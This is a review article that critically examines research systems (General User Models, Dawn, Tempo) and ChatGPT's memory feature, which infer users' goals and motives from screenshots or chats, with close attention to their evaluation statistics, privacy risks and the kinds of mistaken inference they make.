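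Some GUMs also gave too much weight to one part of a person's life, such as their finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. Someone who bought a tent last week may have several recent emails about camping without caring much about it. Screenshots show more than an inbox does, but they miss what people do on their phones or away from any device. GUMs also sometimes made simpler mistakes, such as referring to programs that were not on the computer or linking two unrelated propositions.

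### From observations to motives

Zhao and colleagues regard GUM propositions as mostly descriptions of what people do, and wanted a system that would infer why. Their method, behavior latticing, infers motives from combinations of observations. For example, a person might spend an afternoon on administrative tasks. If they have also volunteered for extra duties in their lab, this suggests that they take on too much, but if they have left several urgent tasks unfinished, it suggests that they are using small jobs to put off larger ones.

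For computer use, the lattice has three layers. The bottom layer consists of observations that a language model draws from descriptions of the screen. The model is instructed not to assume that other people's content reflects the person's own feelings, since someone reading a sad article is not necessarily sad. Instead, it is told to infer thoughts and feelings from actions such as typing, pausing, deleting and switching between programs.

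To build the middle layer, a language model takes one day's observations and looks for groups of them that form a pattern or seem to contradict one another. For each group, it writes an "insight" with a title, a short description of the motive and links to the supporting observations. An observation can support several insights or none. The model then builds the top layer from the daily insights in the same way, considering which recur across days, which apply only in certain settings and which conflict.

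Amy, the Overleaf user, for example, asked ChatGPT to make her draft more theoretically grounded, then objected that the result was too pretentious. She also kept adjusting its wording to match her own style. The lattice infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible, and it applies this inference only when she is presenting academic work.

Amy could follow the links from this insight down to her own requests and see where it came from, but not whether it was the right interpretation. She may just have disliked the prose. Because each layer uses only the output of the layer below, a misreading of one day can become evidence for a conclusion about the whole week. Insights have no confidence scores, so no one can calculate a Brier score for them.

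### Greater depth, uncertain accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested the insights on nine people, all graduate students or research assistants in computer science, who recorded their screens for at least four days. Each person rated equal numbers of insights and GUM propositions about themselves, giving 174 ratings. On a scale from −3 to +3, the insights averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participant was, and the propositions averaged −0.37. The propositions scored higher for accuracy, averaging 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the insights.

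The difference in depth is large and very unlikely to be chance. The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the researchers conclude that the insights add depth "without sacrificing accuracy". The data do not establish this, because a real gap can still miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the two kinds of statement were equally accurate, a gap at least this big would appear about 8% of the time.

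The reported averages differ by 0.42 points, with a test statistic of 1.76, so the standard error (the uncertainty in the difference) is roughly 0.42 / 1.76 = 0.24. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from the insights being about 0.9 points less accurate to about 0.05 points more accurate. If the true gap were 0.42 points, a study with this much uncertainty would fail to detect it more than half the time.

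In other analyses of the same ratings, the gap is significant under a rank-based test (p = 0.04) but not under a model that accounts for each person having given many ratings (p = 0.09). To show that the two are about equally accurate, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a gap is negligible, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. Zhao and colleagues had expected the insights to be less accurate, because interpreting behaviour is riskier than describing it.

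### Dawn and the twelve-person test

To test whether deeper insights about a person lead to better help, the researchers built Dawn, an agent that uses such insights to decide what to do for someone. Twelve other participants, all students, recorded their screens for at least four days. Dawn drew insights from the first three days and looked for tasks in the last one. A language model scored how much each task would benefit from knowledge of the person, and Dawn kept only tasks that scored above 0.75 out of 1. For each of these, it retrieved the two most relevant insights and proposed two actions.

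A comparison agent proposed actions based on facts about the task instead of insights. For example, when one participant was writing a report on AI and social media, the comparison agent offered to draft an outline. Dawn offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, because one of its insights was that the participant switched between platforms more often when her work felt uncertain.

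Participants rated 140 proposed actions for 35 tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's actions averaged 4.60 for addressing participants' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the other agent's (p = 0.01). Both agents' actions averaged 4.87 for usefulness on the immediate task. Participants gave 40% of Dawn's actions a 6 or 7 for addressing their needs, but gave 14% a 1 or 2.

These ratings are for proposed actions. When the researchers had the agent carry out a sample of them, it completed 72%, and participants rated the quality between "somewhat poorly" and "neither poorly nor well". The needs result is still better evidence for the insights than agreement with a statement, because participants were comparing two offers of help. But it doesn't show that the insights were right about each person, since many students with a report to write might welcome small tasks and scheduled breaks.

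### When the method looks for tension

The language model is asked for at least three insights and told that insights often grow from contradictions, so it will probably find some tension even when a person has had a fairly contented week. One of the twelve participants described their insights as "dramatized". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to overinterpret behaviour, and they suggest letting the model express uncertainty or decline to interpret.

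The system's insights about another participant presented the time they spent cooking with friends as a problem because it was in tension with their research. The participant began to wonder whether their life was in disarray because they cooked too much. On reflection, they agreed that the two were in tension but not that this was bad for them. The system had observed the behaviour correctly and identified a real tension, but it wrongly assumed that research should come first. Zhao and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism here.

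A longer recording would have included some ordinary weeks, which would have helped the participant whose spring break the system mistook for her normal life. It would not have corrected the mistake about cooking, because it would only have shown more evenings with friends.

### Would the statements fit someone else?

In both studies, only the person the system observed judged its statements. People know a good deal about themselves that no outsider does, and participants in the email study rejected about a quarter of the GUM's propositions. But accepting a statement shows only that a person recognises themselves in it, and people can recognise themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone.

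Several of the email study's accepted propositions are of this kind, such as that one participant valued their privacy and that another knew investments could lose money. One participant thought people should use the propositions instead of zodiac signs, whose descriptions also fit almost anyone. The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept such descriptions as accurate portraits of oneself. Sapkota and colleagues raise this concern about their own system, after several participants accepted inferences that felt validating without checking the evidence.

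A simple control would be to mix in statements the system wrote about someone else, without telling participants which were which. Neither study did this. Shaikh and colleagues compared the GUM with cut-down versions of itself, and Zhao and colleagues compared insights with GUM propositions, but every statement came from the rater's own data. If people accepted 76% of the statements about themselves and, say, 60% of those about a stranger, most of the agreement would come from the statements being true of many people. The stranger would have to be similar to the participant, because a computer scientist would easily recognize that a proposition about civil engineering was about someone else. Researchers could test Dawn in the same way, by giving it another student's insights for a similar task.

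Ratings also cover only what the system stated, so a GUM could score well while missing the goal that matters most to a person. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving AI systems set questions about people's habits, preferences and plans. The systems use only the files on a computer, and their replies are compared with answers that human annotators have checked. For one question, the system must suggest a good plan for a particular afternoon by combining the person's calendar with their usual routine. The best system got 48.3% of such questions right. But each of the three people in the test is a composite of several real users, so there is no one who could say whether an inferred goal was theirs.

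Predicting decisions is another way to avoid self-ratings. Wu (2026), in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, built profiles of 100 authors on a Reddit forum where people judge who is in the wrong in a dispute. Each profile was based only on posts unrelated to the decision being predicted. The predictions were right 61% of the time with a profile and 58% without one, compared with 50% by chance. With only 100 authors, the three-point gain could easily be luck.

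Tests of LongNAP, the model that predicts what people do next on their phones, come closer to providing the missing control. Shaikh and colleagues trained some versions on one person's data each and another on data from ten people, then tested the shared version on five other people. For those five, the versions trained on their own data scored an average of 0.38 for similarity to what they did next, compared with about 0.26 for the shared version. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments divided the data differently and the shared version could still look up each new person's earlier activity, but it suggests that the personal models had learned something specific to each individual. However, they had learned how people behave, and the researchers point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a program that helps them procrastinate more.

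## Tempo: long-term goals inferred in a week and edited by the user

To help a procrastinator, a program would need to know what they are putting off and why it matters to them. Sapkota and colleagues, a Stanford group that includes two of the General User Model's creators, built Tempo to infer such long-term goals from screenshots. They presented it in November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. Because the same behaviour can serve different goals, Tempo lets the user revise its inferences and keeps later inferences consistent with the revisions. The researchers call this co-creation, meaning that the user and the software build the list of goals together.

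In the paper's relocation example, Tempo first infers that the user is trying to move to a more affordable city. The user rewrites this as trying to build a stable home for a growing family, and Tempo keeps the new wording.

### Four levels, from clicks to strivings

Tempo sorts behaviour into operations, actions, activities and strivings. The lower three levels come from activity theory, which the Soviet psychologist Leontev set out in *Activity, consciousness, and personality* (1978). He paired activities with motives, actions with goals, and operations with the conditions in which people carry them out. Sapkota's group added strivings to cover what people pursue across many settings, because an activity is tied to a particular one.

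An operation is a small step, such as a click or a scroll, which Tempo records without its purpose. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that can read images, transcribes the screenshots and extracts the operations. Tempo then groups the operations into actions, starting a new action whenever the person's intention seems to change, even within the same application. For example, messaging a friend about a football match, searching for news of the player Gareth Bale's retirement and reading his Wikipedia biography form a single action, following up on the conversation about football.

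Activities are recurring patterns of actions with a shared motive. Tempo proposes groups of actions that are similar in content or close together in time. It compares each group with the activities it has stored, then matches the group to one of them, updates a description, merges several activities or creates a new one. An activity stays provisional until it recurs.

Tempo does much of its interpretation at this level. The paper's first author had watched classical music performances, ordered food, researched health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo grouped these actions into one activity, managing homesickness and cultural identity. One level up, it inferred a striving to preserve family connections and cultural identity while easing the isolation of life abroad. Each of the four actions has a more ordinary explanation, and someone who saw only the screen would probably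 not think of homesickness.

Before storing a set of strivings, Tempo has the language model critique it using 21 checks. A goal that a person could finish counts as a project, not a striving. The model also replaces "wants to" with a description of what the person is actively doing, and every striving must be supported by some behaviour. Other checks test whether the set captures the key conflicts in the person's life, which Zhao and colleagues' method also looks for.

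Tempo requires behavioural evidence of a striving, which departs from the original idea. *Purposeful Action and the Striving for the Sacred* (Emmons, 2007) describes strivings as consciously accessible goals that reflect what a person is trying to do, which may differ from what they are doing. Someone who keeps resolving to call their parents and keeps failing could list this as a striving, but Tempo would have no calls to infer it from. Conversely, one participant said that some of the goals Tempo found were so far in the background that they never explicitly thought about them.

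Emmons also had to choose between classifying people's goals himself and letting them do it. In his study of spiritual strivings, people gave high ratings for sacred meaning to goals such as "remain helpful" and "not to dwell on my disability". An outsider would probably have classified these as goals about kindness and health. Even a correctly worded goal can therefore leave out why it matters to the person.

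### Twelve questions before the recording starts

Tempo asks people to describe themselves before it records anything. The first questions are about their main roles, a typical weekday, what takes up their time and energy, their sources of stress, and recent or coming changes in their life. Six more are about what matters most to them, or concerns them most, in work, relationships, personal growth, health, finances and education. A final question is for anything else that would help explain their computer use. People can revise their answers when their circumstances change.

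A person's long-term goals often don't show on their screen. Someone caring for a sick parent may leave no trace of it on a laptop except unexplained gaps in activity. Every stage of Tempo's analysis therefore combines passive observation with information requested from the user.

Sapkota and colleagues say that the questions don't ask people to specify their goals, but the six about what matters most come close. A person who answers "giving my children a settled home" has nearly named a striving. In terms of Bayes' rule, the self-description changes the prior. The school searches could not distinguish between the mover's two possible goals, but an answer about a growing family would shift their probabilities before Tempo took its first screenshot.

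### How an edit binds later inferences

The user can change the hierarchy in four ways:

| Edit | What the user can change |
|---|---|
| Rewrite | The wording of a striving or an activity |
| Reassign | Which striving an activity belongs to |
| Remove | A striving, activity or action that is wrong or unrepresentative |
| Merge | Two strivings or two activities that belong together |

Users can remove individual screenshots from the evidence, but they cannot edit operations, which the researchers regard as records of what happened on the screen.

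Tempo flags whatever the user has changed and includes the flags in its later instructions to the language model. The model must keep rewritten text word for word, leave reassigned activities where the user put them, and not recreate a goal the user has rejected. Any notes the user adds outweigh what Tempo infers from behaviour. Because language models don't always follow instructions, Tempo also checks the model's output before saving it. If the model relabels a striving the user has rewritten, Tempo discards the change.

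Rejecting a goal is harder to enforce than rewriting it. Software can easily check that the user's rewritten sentence has stayed the same, but the model might propose a rejected goal again in different words, and recognising it would require more interpretation.

In one of the researchers' own examples of an edit, the first author noticed a striving about building social capital and professional visibility among researchers in human-computer interaction. Under it, Tempo had labelled one activity as managing engagement with the lab community and professional presence. The author selected this activity and found that it was actually administrative work, since the evidence was Slack notifications about ethics board paperwork and the coordination of a paper.

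The notifications were real, and Tempo was wrong only about their purpose. The author corrected the error by removing one activity. Without the middle levels, they would have had to find the relevant screenshots among hundreds. Tempo then moved that activity's actions to a research activity and merged two strivings into one about becoming a reliable member of the field through rigorous research, mentorship and peer support.

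The author had not asked for that merger or written the new striving. Tempo inferred it because the author had corrected a single activity, and the author then had to check the new striving too. It still mentions the author's place in the community, so Tempo dropped the mistaken evidence but kept part of the idea.

Binding edits can also go out of date. If the person planning the move rewrites the goal as a stable home for the family, and realises a year later that they wanted to leave their community, Tempo would still keep the old wording. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future versions should ask people to revisit old strivings and point out when new behaviour no longer fits them.

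### A week with fourteen people

To test Tempo, the researchers recruited 19 people by word of mouth and through their institution's messaging channels. Five did not finish or recorded too little data. The remaining 14 included eight doctoral students, three postdoctoral researchers and a startup founder. They ran Tempo on their own MacBooks for seven days, then came to the lab for an hour to rate and edit their strivings.

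The researchers estimate that 500 screenshots correspond to about an hour of active screen time. The median participant contributed 1,498 screenshots over the week of recording, so for half of the participants, Tempo inferred life goals from about three hours of computer use or less, together with their self-descriptions. The largest contribution, 9,435 screenshots, came to about 19 hours.

Two reduced versions processed the same screenshots. One kept the hierarchy but lacked the self-description, while the other lacked both and inferred strivings directly from descriptions of the screen. Participants rated the strivings from all three versions without knowing which version had produced them. They rated 80% of the full version's strivings positively for accuracy, compared with 79% for each reduced version. The full version produced about 69 strivings in total, so one percentage point is less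 than one striving.

| Average rating, from −3 to +3 | Neither | Hierarchy only | Full Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each striving: something I do or try to do | 1.37 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Each striving: currently matters to me | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Whole set: captures what I am trying to achieve | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Whole set: showed me new goals or connections | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Whole set: reflects what matters to me | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

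The simplest version scored highest for accuracy on average, perhaps because its strivings stayed closer to what people had been doing. For one participant, it produced a statement about refining the feel of his computer game through play-testing. Full Tempo described him as developing games independently to establish a professional identity beyond his degree. Both could be true, but the first is easier to confirm and less informative about his life.

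The self-description most clearly improved how well strivings matched people's priorities. Participants rated 87% of the full version's strivings positively on this, compared with 73% when Tempo had the hierarchy alone. Across all four questions about individual strivings, the self-description raised ratings by an estimated 0.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57) in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and for the number of strivings. Without those adjustments, the average ratings differ by only 0.10 points.

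The gain in alignment is uncertain for two reasons. First, people said what mattered most to them in the self-description, and a week later they rated whether each striving captured something that currently mattered to them, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising their own answers. Second, the version with neither feature averaged 1.38 on this question, close to the full version's 1.46, so the self-description may mostly have made up for a loss of alignment that came with the hierarchy.

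One participant was astonished that Tempo had identified their sense of purpose, which involved mentoring others and following development in their home country. But Tempo had the participant's answers about what mattered most to them as well as their screenshots. None of the three versions used only the twelve answers, so the study can't show how much the screenshots added.

The hierarchy made little difference to the ratings of individual strivings, but participants thought the whole set represented them better, by an estimated 0.72 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.34). One participant said that without the hierarchy, more of the strivings felt like things they just did, such as using a terminal or watching YouTube. The hierarchical versions produced fewer strivings, so the gain did not come from listing more goals. Adding the self-description did not clearly improve the set as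 a whole any further.

Tempo was less successful at revealing goals that people hadn't thought about. Even with the hierarchy, average ratings for this were only slightly above neutral.

### Editing with the reasoning in view

In the second part of the lab session, each participant edited strivings in two interfaces, with the order balanced across participants. One showed each striving beside the raw screenshots used to infer it. The other let participants open a striving to see its activities, then the actions within each activity, with the screenshots alongside.

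Thirteen of the 14 participants (93%) agreed that the hierarchical view let them understand why Tempo had generated each goal, compared with six (43%) for the screenshots. All 14 found the evidence in the hierarchy useful, compared with ten for the screenshots. Participants also felt somewhat more in control with the hierarchy and more able to change what was wrong. In the screenshot view, they used over a third of their clicks to browse images. One participant could see that a goal was wrong but didn't know how to edit it based on what the software had captured.

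However, the two views showed different strivings. Those in the hierarchical view came from the full version, while those in the screenshot view came from the version with neither the hierarchy nor the self-description. People had fewer strivings to edit in the hierarchical view, an average of 4.9 instead of 6.6, and these were already more representative of them. That could explain part of the difference in how confident they were in the edited result. It is less likely to explain the large gap in transparency, which averaged 2.14 for the hierarchy and 0 for the screenshots. To separate the effect of the view from that of the strivings, researchers would have to show the same strivings in both views.

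The ratings also measure how editing felt to participants. Researchers could plant a known mistake in each view to test whether the hierarchy helps people find errors or only makes the reasoning feel clearer. Even after editing the hierarchy, participants were only moderately confident that it represented their goals accurately, averaging 1.29 on the same scale.

Three of the 14 preferred the screenshots. One found that view simpler, and another thought its longer list of strivings felt more complete and so more accurate. A third participant liked parts of the hierarchy but wanted fewer actions. The detail that helps someone trace an error also makes the hierarchy slower to edit, and people in a hurry may skip it.

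### Confident mistakes and easy acceptance

The self-description sometimes caused Tempo to make mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." Another thought that some strivings came from interpreting mundane actions with too much weight on the answers on the form. The researchers also found that the full version sometimes used the self-description to produce confident strivings that the person's behaviour did not support.

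This is a risk of any strong prior. If someone writes that they are worried about their career, an evening of programming can look like preparation for a new one, although it may only be a chore for their current project. The behaviour fits both explanations, so the interpretation depends on what the person wrote on the form. Tempo then stores the inferred goal with the programming as evidence, which makes the goal look better supported than it is. Sapkota and colleagues conclude that Tempo needs a more systematic way to weigh the self-description against behaviour. They also suggest requiring a minimum amount of evidence for each striving, because Tempo sometimes merged unrelated activities that looked similar or happened at about the same time.

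Users can easily miss mistakes of this kind when they are flattering, and some participants did not check the evidence for strivings they found validating. The confident, polished style of language models probably makes this worse, and Tempo's rule against the phrase "wants to" might too. "Is building a stable home" sounds more certain than "may want a stable home", though both are based on the same searches. The researchers suggest that the interface mark speculative strivings.

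People can check a striving by opening the activities beneath it in the hierarchy, but someone who already likes the striving as a description of themselves has little reason to.

### When the user cannot name the right goal

Some participants, by contrast, could tell that a striving was wrong, and sometimes where the reasoning had gone wrong, but could not write a better one. Being able to rewrite the striving doesn't help them, and removing it leaves them without an alternative. The participant who admitted not knowing the real goal suggested that Tempo could offer a few options to choose from.

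Sapkota and colleagues favour this idea, and also propose letting people ask, in conversation, why the software had grouped certain behaviour together. Options would probably help, because recognising a goal is easier than composing one. But the same model that made the mistake would generate them, and the right goal might not be among them. The person might also settle for whichever option sounded best. Showing the behaviour that distinguishes the options would give the person something besides the wording to judge by. For the mover, that behaviour might be rejecting every home near their current friends.

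Tempo could also record the goal behind an activity as "unknown". That would be accurate until the person finds another explanation to replace the one they rejected, which may take months. But Tempo's instructions require every activity to be placed under some striving, and when a user removes a striving, Tempo reassigns its activities. The school searches would then count as evidence for some other goal, even though the user had only said what the searches were not for.

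### Behaving differently for the recorder

Several participants changed their behaviour because Tempo was recording it. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. The researchers warn that strivings inferred from such a week may describe who the person would like to be. They had already found that Tempo gave too much weight to work, because people do more of their work than their private life on a laptop. Blocking WhatsApp would make this worse. If the person planning a move blocked it, Tempo would still record their spreadsheet of costs but not the messages to their partner.

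Research on other kinds of recording suggests that most people react less than this. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies and estimated that 15% of participants reported changing their behaviour because of a camera (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%). The results varied widely and the studies were at high risk of bias. Six publications in the wider review reported that people became more comfortable or reacted less as they spent longer on camera. Some of Tempo's participants likewise became less aware of the recording during the week.

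*Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity*, a study of physical activity, found little if any detectable change when researchers began observing people without giving them an unfamiliar device. Tempo also ran on a familiar device, but it recorded the contents of people's messages and documents, which reveal much more about them than their activity levels do.

People may also change their behaviour to suit what they think the software values. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college places. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical than people who expected a human assessor, because they believed that AI prizes analytical traits. In one study they also described themselves as more analytical than people who expected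 no assessment. Tempo's participants had no job at stake, so the effect may be weaker for them. But if users assume that a goal-inferring program approves of hard work, they will tend to change their behaviour in the same direction, and collecting more data from the same week won't average out those changes.

This distortion can sometimes make a striving easier to infer. The participant who suppressed distractions may have shown more clearly than usual what they were trying to do. Tempo might then identify the goal correctly but misjudge how much of an ordinary week the person devotes to it.

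Recording for longer would probably reduce the effect, but users may forget that Tempo is running. One participant did, and asked about its privacy protections only afterwards. Users can pause the recording or exclude applications, but only if they remember that it is on.

Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge other reasons for a longer study. One week is too short to establish whether a striving lasts, even though participants generally rated the strivings as ongoing patterns in their lives. Testing whether corrections improve later inferences, which is the main promise of binding edits, would take more than one editing session. The participants were also volunteers who were comfortable with AI tools and willing to have their screens recorded. One of them pointed out that their life goals depended on a history that began before they owned the laptop.

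### More sensitive than the screenshots

The researchers designed the hierarchy so that other programs could use it, and they built two prototypes, one of which is an assistant that makes suggestions. When the first author browsed a family health-monitoring service late at night, a version without the hierarchy suggested comparing products or bookmarking the page. With the hierarchy, the assistant linked the browsing to the author's family ties and an approaching deadline. It suggested setting aside 30 minutes to finish evaluating the service and sending the parents an update.

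The other prototype, a coach, told the first author that the parts of life that grounded them were "being squeezed into the margins" and proposed a call home before the usual late-night food order. These examples come from the first author's own use, so they show what the hierarchy makes possible but not how often people would welcome such advice. They also make a misattribution more serious, since a wrong striving could lead a program to advise someone about their parents.

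A screenshot of the health-monitoring page shows an interest in a product. The hierarchy also contains the inference that the author feels isolated abroad and is neglecting family for work, alongside similar inferences about the rest of their life. Sapkota and colleagues therefore consider the hierarchy more sensitive than any single screenshot, and say future systems should protect it as carefully as a password or other credential. In their study, Tempo stored its files on participants' computers but sent material to Google's cloud for analysis under a university agreement. The researchers deleted everything at the end. They also warn that planted content could mislead Tempo, as it could a GUM.

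Commercial software has begun to keep similar records, though about current work rather than life goals. OpenAI's *Chronicle* page describes an optional feature of its coding app, Codex, that builds memories from what is on the screen. The page warns that the feature stores these memories unencrypted and increases the risk of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI system. OpenAI deletes the recordings after six hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on*, but the memories remain on the computer indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*.

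Deleting recordings quickly protects people from snooping, but it also destroys the evidence they would need to find out where a mistaken memory came from. The first author could correct Tempo's claim about community building because the Slack notifications were still available.

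## ChatGPT: what it stores about users and how they judge its inferences

Unlike Tempo, which uses screenshots, ChatGPT works from what users type, usually to get help with a particular task. OpenAI keeps each conversation in the user's history unless they delete it, so someone who finds a mistaken memory can often reread the message it came from. They may still be surprised that the memory exists, because ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked.

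### From a list of notes to a running summary

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short entries, called saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the latest version, these entries tended to go out of date. The technology site Thurrott reported that they could also contradict one another.

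In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which selects what to remember from past chats. On 4 June 2026 it began releasing a stronger version, which draws on many conversations to keep its information about the user up to date. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT uses relevant facts about the user, follows their preferences and notices when circumstances have changed. For example, a user who has said they are vegetarian should get vegetarian meal ideas. These evaluations don't measure how often ChatGPT infers something about a user that the user would reject. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT plans a few days in Singapore and advises against street-food centres on the first night because "you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have said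 exactly that, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from a single complaint about one restaurant.

As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of remembered information. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, highlight a passage and type a correction. Some answers also come with a list of the chats, files or emails that contributed to them. But OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer, so users can't rely on either to confirm that ChatGPT hasn't made a particular inference.

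Removing information is more complicated, because each control leaves something behind:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention this again | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry | Mentions of the same information in past chats |
| Delete a chat | Removes that conversation | Any saved memory ChatGPT made from it |
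| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Delete and turn off memory | Erases what the summary contains and switches the feature off | Past chats |

If a user turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. If the person planning a move deletes "wants a cheaper city" but keeps the conversations about rents, ChatGPT could infer that goal from them again. Tempo has a rule that a rejected goal must stay rejected, but OpenAI's help page describes nothing similar. To keep a subject out of memory, a user can open a temporary chat, which neither creates nor updates memories.

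### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

The best evidence of what ChatGPT stores comes from the older list of saved memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them for research. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

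The researchers checked whether users had asked for each entry by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found a request for only 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked. The search words they list are in English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have had to miss hundreds to change the overall result. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save, without being asked, details it considers useful.

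The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the content of the entries. Using definitions from the GDPR, it found personal data in 28% of them, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%. The 28% is therefore a rough figure, since someone who marked every entry as having no personal data would agree with the model about 72% of the time.

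The model also classified 7% of entries, about 140, as containing data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user explicitly asks. Even if all 84 requests had been for sensitive details, roughly 60 such entries would have been saved without a request. Health was the most common subject, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories.

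Psychological content appeared in 52% of the entries, which is the result most relevant to goals. GPT-4o labelled the entries for seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, then checked its labels in a second pass. These labels are more reliable, since the researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the model 93%. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of all entries. Nearly every user with any memories had at least one that mentioned a desire.

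The "desires" category, however, covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, so it would include a taste in music as well as an entry in which a user "expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". Dash and colleagues give no separate figure for goals, let alone strivings. They describe desires as more durable than emotions, but they assumed this of the category as a whole and did not check whether any particular desire lasted.

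The labels also depend on wording. The researchers told the model to count a mental state only if the entry expressed it, for instance with "wants" or "believes". If ChatGPT tends to turn requests into sentences beginning "User wants", more entries will be labelled as desires, whether or not the users care much about what they asked for.

### Why "grounded" does not mean true

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users had said, and describe them as a faithful representation of the conversations. But the 84% is the average proportion of words in each memory that also appeared in the user's history. This is a weak measure of whether the meaning was preserved, since "User wants to move for the family" and "User does not want to move for the family" would score almost the same.

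The average falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the entry. A longer text will contain more of the entry's words, but the full history also includes memories that ChatGPT saved earlier. If ChatGPT had wrongly recorded that someone wanted a cheaper city, that entry would count as support for a later one repeating the mistake. The researchers suggest that old memories may influence new ones.

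The researchers also had GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and judge how well the history supported the entry's meaning. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with nearly all of them. Some of the low ratings were probably too low, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to.

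One participant asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy during the day, and ChatGPT recorded that the user "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". GPT-4o rated this as a logical inference. Another wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since the user might have been looking for music for someone else. A weakly supported memory can still be true, and this one probably is, because most people who ask for bands like Nirvana like the band.

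The reverse matters more for goals, because an entry can repeat the user's words exactly and still be wrong about what the user wants. People ask ChatGPT for help with other people's problems, with fiction and with ideas they soon drop. If the person planning a move typed "I want to live somewhere cheaper" and later rejected that goal, a memory of that statement would still be grounded. Dash and colleagues never asked participants whether the entries were true of them, so neither the 84% nor the 77% measures that kind of accuracy.

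### Judging inferences from one's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers generated the inferences with their software, which adapts the method behind the General User Model. The inferences therefore show what a language model could conclude from someone's chats, not what OpenAI had concluded.

The software read up to four of the user's messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations. It produced an average of 411 inferences per person from an average of 208 messages, or about two per message. It sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked the inference that stood out most to them, and the software then added the remaining one it rated most sensitive. This gave nearly everyone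 12 inferences to judge.

Monteiro and colleagues' participants agreed that 77% of the inferences were accurate, were neutral about 7% and disagreed with the rest. This is close to the 76% in the General User Model's email study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Monteiro's participants mostly judged striking or sensitive inferences. Bland ones might have scored higher. As in the Stanford studies, nobody judged inferences about a stranger for comparison.

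On average, participants rated their comfort with the software having made these inferences at 4.0 out of 5. They also reported much more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal, because it brought out patterns they would not have noticed in the chats. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. An inference about persevering under strain upset one participant because it brought back memories of caring for someone while studying.

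Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them. They gave an average comfort rating of 3.17 to inferences they found intrusive but had expected, and 1.74 to those they found intrusive and surprising. Fifteen participants were troubled by how the software could have inferred something. One of them was taken aback by the suggestion that she might be socially isolated. She didn't say it was wrong, but she hadn't realised that her conversations could reveal it.

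Participants rated 22 inferences, about 10%, as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software treated a detail of the job as a fact about the applicant. Another had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the software inferred an interest in acting. The software gave a third participant someone else's name. It could trace each inference to the user's messages, but it had misinterpreted why the text was there. The General User Model made the same kind of mistake with a phishing email.

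### Correct but unwelcome

Participants considered 166 inferences accurate but thought 23 of them were not worth the system having. Some people used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to retain anything about their family or emotions. One participant agreed with an inference about how she planned things but couldn't imagine why a chatbot would need it.

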